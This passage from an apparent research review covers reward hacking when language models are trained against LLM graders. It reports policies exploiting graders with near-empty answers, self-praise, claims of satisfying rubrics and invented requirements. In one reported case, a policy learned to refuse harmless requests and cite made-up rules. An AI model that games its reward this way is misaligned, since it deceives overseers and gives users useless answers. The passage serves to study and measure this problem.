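These correlations do not prove that the rubrics caused the behaviour. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers edited 300 medical answers from an untrained model and measured how the reward changed. On a 100-point scale, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct but unrequested material raised it by 22.7. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it.

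A rubric can reward false certainty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence cannot settle. In one case, a response that stated a probability of exactly 0.0 per cent scored 64 points more than an honest response.

Length may also account for much of the apparent improvement on HealthBench. OpenAI explains in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and it now subtracts 2.99 points from HealthBench scores for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The medical policy trained with the strong grader gained 9.6 points while its HealthBench answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Applying the adjustment would shrink that gain to about 1.4 points, though this is only a rough guide because OpenAI derived the adjustment from its own models.

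### Missing criteria or added-up points?

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the reward would remove the problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same starting model, prompts and rubrics but a different grader. With the standard rubric reward, the average medical answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. One answer about a cough repeatedly signed off with "Stay well!" and started again. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model in only 3.1 per cent of comparisons.

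Giving more weight to the criteria about unwanted content raised this win rate to only 8.5 per cent, and adding general criteria for necessity and factual correctness instead raised it to only 4.3 per cent. Making the reward depend on both the rubric score and the share of sentences that were necessary and correct raised it to 68.0 per cent. These results support the view that the standard reward does not effectively penalise surplus content, and suggest that adding a few items to a long checklist will not correct this.

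*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up points, because a policy that misses the crucial decision can recover the lost points with easy extras. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and tested on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The table shows the results.

| Reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
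| Standard rubric reward | 26.0 |
| Standard reward, lower limit on length | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 |
| Standard reward plus one criterion for answering the question and staying in scope | 34.2 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss without changing their wording. Lowering the length limit shortened answers by 42 per cent but hardly improved the score, so length alone does not explain the damage. Adding one criterion helped almost as much as grouping, which suggests that missing rules matter too. This criterion carried at least a fifth as much weight as all the others combined, which may be why it helped more than the general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added. Combining it with criteria that were both grouped and rewritten raised the score to 43.1, still well below the untrained model's score.

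### Beyond medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues studied only two domains, and the reversal does not appear everywhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports comparisons in dialogue and writing that used no rubric. The table shows how often two judges preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the responses.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) |
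|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The judges disagreed almost completely about the same science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the trained model's more complete answers worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6 Luna did not. Whether training against a rubric makes answers worse can therefore depend on how a judge weighs completeness against focus.

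Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue, though GPT-5.6 Luna did so only narrowly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead checked four separate qualities, the trained model's dialogue answers scored 7.1 points lower than the untrained model's, mostly because they were more redundant. The experiment tested only single replies, so it cannot show how users would react to the redundancy over a long conversation.

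## Which weaknesses a model learns to exploit, and when

A flaw in the grader affects training only if the policy writes responses that trigger it. Which flaws the policy learns to exploit, and how soon, therefore depends on the policy as well as the grader.

### Near-empty answers that earn full reward

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case from a failed training run. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader. The grader had a reference answer and only had to judge whether the model's answer matched it. During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94 per cent of the trained model's responses were the same short phrase, which introduced a solution without giving one. The grader approved about 90 per cent of the model's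 responses. The run included a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), which was evidently too weak to prevent the collapse.

The researchers then tested other graders on five sets of maths and general questions, using ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, punctuation marks and generic opening phrases. None of these responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The last column gives the worst combination of response and question set.

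| Grader | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

A low average acceptance rate can hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten responses almost every time but accepted one of them on 87 per cent of competition maths problems. The rate also depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 0.7 per cent on general exam questions and 28.2 per cent on the competition problems, so a developer who tested it only on the exam questions would have thought it safe.

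Surprisingly, a grader may accept an empty answer even when its prompt contains the right one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some graders solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with that solution, ignoring the policy's response. When they left the question out of the prompt, the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted empty answers fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on primary-school maths. On a broader set of reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

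To fix this, they added training data to the 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a grader. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled that sentence as a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples. The resulting grader had an average false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, although the added examples contained none of the ten test responses. It agreed with human verdicts about as well as the other team's grader did.

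Most of the improvement came from ordinary grading examples. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had an average rate of 12.6 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the other team's version, which was trained only on the original 160,000 examples. The added examples helped most in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent. These tests used fixed responses, so they cannot show whether a policy in training would find some other way to fool the repaired grader.

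### Exposure

Knowing what a grader wrongly accepts is not enough to predict what a policy will exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small grader on labelled verdicts about maths answers, which made it more accurate. Both versions accepted nonsense in tests, but a policy learned to exploit only the fine-tuned one. The policy trained with the original grader averaged 57.3 on maths benchmarks. The one trained with the fine-tuned grader peaked at 55.6, little more than the 55.0 from a purely rule-based reward.

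Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure. A pattern's exposure is the rate at which the starting policy produces it, multiplied by the grader's false-positive rate for it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

In one run with 256 responses per step, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13 per cent of its responses, and the grader accepted that pattern 61 per cent of the time, which gave about 3.3 rewards per step. The grader accepted a second pattern 90 per cent of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59 per cent of responses, which gave about 1.4 rewards per step. The policy exploited the first pattern, although the grader accepted the second at a higher rate.

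To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers. The grader's verdict was the only reward, and a separate rule-based check recorded which answers were correct. They tracked 14 known patterns, such as a lone symbol, a bare claim to be correct, or an instruction addressed to the grader. The model rarely writes these by itself. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so the exposure would stay below 0.03 even if the grader accepted every one.

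The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and they rotated these rates across three starting policies so that every pattern had each rate once. This made how often the policy wrote a pattern independent of how often a grader accepted it.

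The researchers did 36 main runs with seven graders. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four graders, two levels of difficulty and the three starting policies. Another nine tested three more graders on hard problems, and the last three were controls with no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

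The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The table compares three predictions the researchers could make before training. The last column covers the first 24 runs and gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher value than a randomly chosen unexploited one.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern had the highest value | Exploited pattern ranked above unexploited one (%) |
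|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 97.4 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 runs | 93.7 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 runs | 84.7 |

The false-positive rate alone is a good warning that a pattern is dangerous, but it is much worse at identifying which of several dangerous patterns the policy will exploit first. The grader's overall accuracy did not help. Predicting that less accurate graders would be easier to exploit scored 37.9 per cent in the last column, where guessing would score 50.

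Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the original grader and a fine-tuned version. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in only one, even though the fine-tuned grader was more accurate (97.9 per cent against 93.3). Exposure also explains this result, because the fine-tuned grader accepted a lone symbol on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original.

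The timing followed a simple pattern as well. If $x$ is the exposure in rewards per step, exploitation began at about step

$$t \approx 281\,x^{-1.03}$$

The predicted onset is step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 54 for an exposure of 5, as one would expect if a habit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards. But the predictions are imprecise. For a predicted onset at step 82, the range that should contain 90 per cent of cases ran from step 44 to step 153. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

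The 12 successful predictions are less independent than they look, because the runs shared three starting policies. The researchers had also replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with planted patterns, which is far more contamination than a real data set is likely to contain. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the other two predictors gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs, and each onset fell within its predicted range.

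Newer graders seem to have fewer of these flaws, but a single flaw may be enough for a policy to exploit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone symbol on 85 per cent of problems but hardly ever accepted any other pattern. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5 per cent of problems, so the researchers did not train a policy against it.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

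All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems. The original model solved hard problems about 17 per cent of the time and easy ones 76 per cent of the time. Among the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, exploitation occurred only in the hard run in seven pairs and only in the easy run in none.

The likely reason is the way GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose a policy writes eight responses, and the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. If an empty answer is the only one accepted, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.354, so its advantage is

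$$\frac{1-0.125}{0.354} \approx 2.47$$

If the grader also accepts five correct answers, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.463, and the empty answer's advantage is only 0.54. (This standard deviation uses a divisor of seven instead of eight, so it is slightly larger than the formula in the earlier GRPO example would give.) The same grading mistake therefore pushes the policy more than four times as hard when the other responses all fail.

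Rejection matters as well. An empty answer that the grader rejects has an advantage of −0.35 when one of the eight responses is accepted, and −1.62 when six are. A trick that works only some of the time can thus pay on hard problems and cost the policy reward on easy ones. If $q$ is the share of all responses that the grader accepts, the average advantage of a pattern is roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

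where FPR is the pattern's false-positive rate. For a pattern that the grader accepts 60 per cent of the time, this is 1.0 when $q$ is 0.2 and −0.08 when $q$ is 0.64. Those values of $q$ are typical of the hard and easy problems in the experiment. On easy problems, even a fairly successful trick did no better than an honest attempt.

The hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, so they differed in more than difficulty. The gap in acceptance rates remained when Lyu and colleagues looked only at problems from one collection, but they did not repeat the training on that collection alone.

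### Later exploits and the training recipe

Blocking one exploit may do little more than lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

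Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these four repeat runs. In the fourth, the grader accepted the predicted pattern on 30 per cent of problems, but it also accepted 26 per cent of the policy's ordinary responses. The pattern therefore offered almost no advantage, and the policy did not learn to use it.

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it is of little use for predicting what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second exploit followed, and each time the grader accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, they are no longer compared mainly with honest answers, and only a more reliable exploit can earn a positive advantage. The policy therefore tends to start with the exploit whose combination of frequency and acceptance earns reward soonest, then move towards the one the grader accepts most reliably, provided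 it still produces that one occasionally.

When a model starts to exploit a weakness also depends on the training recipe. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems whose tests a policy could cheat. They defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which at least half the responses cheated. A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes reached that point later than one that had hardly cheated.

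Cheating tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct programs are too rare to compete much with cheating ones. This is consistent with the role of difficulty in the maths experiments. Sampling more responses per prompt also led to earlier cheating, presumably because the policy had more chances to discover a rare trick.

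Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model under new recipes. The simulator's predictions were typically off by 11.3 per cent. They also used it to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the onset by 97 per cent on average compared with four orderings that were more obvious. Exposure is therefore more useful for comparing the flaws within one planned run than for comparing runs with different recipes.

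### A planted bias in a rubric grader

Exploits are easy to identify in maths but harder with a rubric, because a response can improve and exploit the grader at the same time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two effects using CHERRL, a training environment that Wang and colleagues built with one known bias. One grader scores the response against its rubric from 0 to 1. A second checks for a particular feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. The researchers track the two parts separately to see when the policy starts to earn the bonus at the expense of its rubric score.

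Researchers planted four biases, one at a time, in training on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a data set that tests whether a model follows instructions. The biases favoured particular words, a warm or polite closing, praise of the response itself, and a rigid three-part structure. Six of the eight settings led to reward hacking. In the other two, the policy did not learn to add warm closings on VerInstruct or to use the three-part structure on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced these features in those settings.

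The table lists the six settings in order of onset. The last column shows how the trained policy, which started from Qwen3-4B, scored on a benchmark close to its training task. The benchmark was HealthBench for the medical runs and IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, for the others.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
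| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The onset is the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the favoured feature had both passed set thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common onset step. The choice of thresholds hardly changed the onset for most settings, but for the three-part structure it ranged from step 301 to step 443. They also used the six runs to test an automated agent that looks for the onset in training logs.

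### Why some biases took longer to find

Wang and colleagues explain the differences with an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio is the odds that a successful response contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 10 per cent of successful responses and 18 per cent of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.5. A ratio near or above 1 means that learning to do the task better does not discourage the feature and may reinforce it. If the ratio is well below 1, learning to do the task better discourages the feature, so the policy should take longer to adopt it.

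This explanation fits the self-praise results well but is less convincing for the other biases. The researchers repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Both times, the three-part structure in VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words in HealthBench, so the policy should have found it sooner. But its onsets came later, at steps 316 and 262, compared with 133 and 70 for the words. The odds ratio also leaves out how often the policy writes the feature, which is half of what exposure measures.

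The policy's ability to produce a feature limits how fast that feature spreads in training. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to include each feature, it used the favoured words every time, the warm closing 99 per cent of the time and self-praise 95 per cent of the time, but the three-part structure only 66 per cent of the time. In training, the favoured words went from 20 to 60 per cent of HealthBench responses in 18 steps. The three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent, and changing the bonus made almost no difference to that pace.

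### The effect on other tests

Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. All six policies that hacked their reward did worse, and four of them ended below the starting model. The policies that learned self-praise were the last to start hacking but lost the most, so a late onset does not indicate that the damage will be small.

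A general chat benchmark could have missed the problem. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise from VerInstruct scored 10.5, above both the starting model (10.3) and the policy trained without a bias (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model grading the benchmark rewarded the same habits. They had more reason to trust CHERRL's rubric score, because two of them graded a sample of responses by hand and their grades differed from it by 0.095 points on average.

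### How far this applies to dialogue

A policy cannot earn reward for a pattern it never writes, so the reasoning behind exposure applies to any task, not only mathematics. The specific numbers, including the threshold of 1.92 rewards per step, come from one small policy and pass-or-fail verdicts, and there is little reason to expect them to hold elsewhere.

The finding about hard problems may not carry over either. In the maths experiments, the exploit replaced the answer, so it had to compete with honest attempts. In dialogue, a compliment or a line of self-praise can be added to a good reply, so a model can learn the habit on easy prompts too. Suppose seven replies score 0.90 and an eighth, equally good, scores 0.95 because it ends by praising itself. GRPO divides by the small spread in scores, so the eighth reply gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it were the only accepted answer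 to a hard problem.

Dialogue policies may also learn exploits sooner. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns because the policy almost never wrote them, whereas chat models already write disclaimers, reassurances and long lists. But developers can calculate exposure only for patterns they have thought of and can detect. Although a lone symbol is easy to count, a reply that meets half of a compound criterion has no fixed wording, so counting such replies requires a better grader than the one being exploited.

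CHERRL is closer to dialogue than the maths experiments because it uses rubrics and, in HealthBench, conversational prompts. But its bonus equals half the rubric's range and is added whenever the favoured feature appears, which is probably a stronger and more consistent incentive than most natural biases provide. Reducing the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed the onset of the favoured words in HealthBench from step 70 to step 133, and a weaker bias might take longer still. Real graders may also have several biases that reinforce or mask each other. Neither CHERRL nor the maths experiments continued the conversation after the policy's reply, so they provide no estimate of when exploitation would begin in multi-turn training.

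At least one of the planted habits also arises naturally. Mahmoud and colleagues mention an earlier project in which policies fooled rubric graders by writing long evaluations of their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its response satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. When the researchers had responses regraded with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. By step 600 of training, all eight responses received full marks on 41 per cent of prompts, so on those prompts the rubric score could no longer be higher for a real answer than for a claim to have given one.

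## Whether larger graders and graders that reason are harder to exploit

A more capable grader, or one that reasons before giving its verdict, might avoid the elementary mistake of giving full marks to a response for claiming to satisfy the rubric. Tests on fixed responses support this. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen3 models were about 10 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench when they reasoned in writing first, for less than twice the computation. But that study trained no policies. Huang and colleagues trained policies on maths problems and found that graders that wrote out their verdicts were easier to exploit than graders that only classified the answer.

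### Graders trained to imitate a larger one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale compared graders with and without written reasoning in long training runs on general user requests. The reference grader, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, mainly for how precisely they followed the user's instruction. The graders used in training were Qwen3 models that learned to predict those scores.

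The graders without reasoning, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the scores alone. The reasoning graders, which had 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning followed. If the reference score was $s$ and the grader predicted $\hat s$, the grader's reward was

$$r = 1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

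or −1 for an unusable score. Predicting 5 instead of 8 therefore still earned 0.89. This stage mostly improved the format, cutting the share of malformed evaluations from between 5 and 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

The researchers trained three policies against these graders with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. Runs with a reasoning grader used half of the 64 GPUs only for grading. The reference grader scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts but did not supply the reward.

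### Similar agreement, opposite trends

Before policy training, graders with and without reasoning agreed with the reference scores similarly well. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning reached 87.8, while the reasoning graders reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

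Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from their own graders. But when the graders did not reason, the reference score peaked and then fell sharply. Larger graders raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty to the run with the largest grader did not help at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning graders, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7B reasoning grader, the score peaked higher and then fell less sharply than with the 1.7B grader that didn't reason.

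The late acceleration turned out to reflect exploitation of the reference grader. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning grader. The policy consistently refused harmless requests, cited invented rules against them, and vouched for its own refusals. A user would have found these responses useless, but the reference grader scored them highly, even though its instructions already included marking down responses crafted to earn a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions to target this behaviour, and the grader still failed to detect it.

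A public benchmark, Arena-Hard, also failed to detect it. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on these prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, but only 39.1 on the hard prompts. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

### Rubrics, reasoning effort and borrowed reasoning

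Liu and colleagues varied the graders to find out why the reference score had stayed high. In one variation, a grader without reasoning used rubrics that the reference grader had written for each prompt. In another, they trained reasoning graders with reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the reference grader's reasoning. In a third, they trained graders on shorter versions of that reasoning.

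| Grader | Agreement with reference | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell despite the rubrics |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's examples | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, imitating short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Fell more than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning |
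| 8B, imitating long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The grader with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still led to a decline, so agreement on ordinary responses poorly predicted what happened in training. Rubrics helped an untrained 14B grader far more, raising its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but the researchers did not use that grader to train a policy.

Reasoning alone did not make a grader hard to exploit. Graders that reasoned but had never seen the reference grader's reasoning led to the same decline as graders that did not reason. An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring improved the reference score only slightly, although its own scores for the policy rose quickly.

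Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a grader's reasoning as well as its verdicts can be critical. A less favourable explanation also fits their results. A smaller grader that closely imitates the larger reference grader's reasoning may also acquire its blind spots, so a policy that learns to exploit the smaller grader will also exploit the larger one. A smaller grader that makes different mistakes leads the policy to exploits that the reference grader can detect. If this explanation is right, imitation made the exploitation harder to detect without making it harder to achieve. The experiment cannot show whether the policies also learned anything useful from the reasoning graders before the exploit became dominant, because the only systematic measures of quality were other language models.

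### The same pattern with pairwise grading

The researchers repeated the comparison with 8-billion-parameter graders that chose the better of two responses. After training, the reasoning grader agreed with the reference on 94.8 per cent of pairs, and the grader without reasoning agreed on 90.0 per cent. During policy training, each response's reward was the share of the other responses to the same prompt that it beat. Comparing every pair made training take about six times as long, so the researchers tried this only with the Llama policy.

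Again the reference score declined with one grader and stayed high with the other, and again the policy had learned to mislead both the reference grader and GPT-4.1. This time it added invented requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked down the competing response for not meeting them. The policy scored 90.8 per cent on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts and 86.2 per cent on its hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 on both. These scores are unusually high for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the benchmark score alone would not have shown that they came from misleading the grader.

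### A different reference, a different winner

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes a similar experiment in creative writing with nearly the opposite result. The reference grader was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict, without reasoning, which of two stories Reddit users had voted for. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its verdicts, either directly or after reasoning, and then chose between the two stories in each pair that a policy wrote during its training.

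The reasoning graders were more accurate on fixed stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with non-reasoning graders reached a higher peak score from the reference grader. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of direct comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning graders also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with non-reasoning graders.

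The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The reasoning graders in the creative-writing study learned from verdicts alone, and Liu and colleagues found that graders trained that way did not prevent the decline. In both studies, the more successful graders also matched the reference grader in whether they reasoned before answering. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* suggests that part of the advantage may reflect preferences shared with the reference instead of better writing. A second grader, a larger Qwen3 model, preferred the stories from the policies trained without reasoning in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94 per cent of those stories began with the same line.

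The evidence on size is more consistent. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best grader without reasoning was the largest, at 14 billion parameters, so increasing the grader's size still helped when it was already larger than the policy. Reasoning graders also improved with size, although the 8-billion-parameter grader did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. These results also rely on the reference grader's scores.

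### Ability, or a lead over the policy?

If larger graders are harder to exploit, the reason could be that they grade better or that they are further ahead of the policy in capability. In the second case, a good grader will become easier to exploit as policies improve, even if its accuracy stays the same.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) favour the second explanation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study mainly about debate as a remedy. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the grader. The policy soon became better than the grader at solving the problems. Its accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising. Weakening the grader further made this happen sooner. But weakening the grader lowers both its absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy, so this result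 cannot separate the two explanations.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the effects of the policy and the grader by pairing different policies with different graders. The task was GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, initially solved 33 and 61 per cent of 200 held-out problems. The graders were chat models with no additional training, from four model families and with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They received the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer. The reward was calculated from the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the solution was correct. None produced written reasoning. Wang tested 12 pairs, with two to four runs for each.

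The graders came to accept more answers in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded this. But no pair's average accuracy on the held-out problems rose by more than 4 percentage points, which is about the size of the sampling error. The table covers the seven graders Wang used with the smaller policy. Discrimination (AUC) is the chance that a grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each grader's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of right answers before training.

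| Grader | Discrimination (AUC) | Wrong answers accepted at the start (%) | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 (%) | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45 | 99 | 9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43 | 99 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27 | 89 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27 | 86 | 25 |
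| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16 | 47 | 33 |

The policies' accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, not strange strings or instructions to the grader. In one, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy set out a problem correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted the answer. In 127 of the 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first error was a wrong plan, and in 54 it was an arithmetic slip.

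### Was the grader to blame for the flat accuracy?

A short training run might fail to improve accuracy even with a perfect reward, so Wang repeated the training with a program that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points for the larger policy (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6) and by 2.2 points for the smaller one (−1.5 to 5.9). The lack of improvement under the graders can therefore be attributed to them only for the larger policy. For the smaller one, the training recipe may have been too weak to teach much in 150 steps, though a weak recipe does not explain why its accuracy collapsed under the worst graders.

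The training logs could give a more favourable impression, because accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, by more than 20 points in some. Sampling is partly random, and training made the policy more likely to give the answer that was already most probable. After 50 steps of training with the Qwen 3B grader, the accuracy of the larger policy's sampled answers had risen by 23 points, but the accuracy of its most probable answers had risen by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training with correct rewards produced the same early pattern.

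### What 12 pairs could not settle

Wang measured how deeply a policy had exploited its grader by dividing the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted by the largest possible rise. If a grader accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers at first and 60 per cent later, the depth would be 40/80, or 0.5. Less discriminating graders were exploited more deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between discrimination and depth. Within each family, the larger grader did better. Across families, size was a poor predictor of depth, which was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen grader, 0.67 for the 8B Llama and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo.

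In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the pair with the larger grader lead reached a depth of 0.5 sooner, which counts against the idea that a larger lead delays exploitation. In the first, this took about 26 steps for the smaller policy with the Qwen 3B grader, which had the larger lead, and 90 for the larger policy with the Qwen 7B grader. In the second, it took about 19 steps for the pair with the larger lead and 37 for the other.

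Wang calculated the lead from the grader's discrimination and the policy's accuracy, so a better grader has a larger lead over the same policy. The data from all 12 pairs do not establish that discrimination predicted either the depth or the speed of exploitation better than the lead did. Only one grader was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did. These pairs therefore barely test the case that most worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is clearly more capable than its grader.

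Discrimination did not fully explain the depth either. Two graders scored 0.70 on it with the larger policy, but the depth reached 0.98 with one and 0.80 with the other. Wang also tested only untrained graders, and Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning could make a grader more accurate but easier to exploit.

The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Wang suggest that larger graders tend to delay exploitation or make it shallower, much as the stronger grader did on medical rubrics, but no grader in either study prevented it. Neither study shows that written reasoning makes a grader robust. Wang's graders did not reason, and with Liu and colleagues' reasoning graders, the reference score stayed high while the policy's responses became useless.

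### What agreement between graders fails to prove

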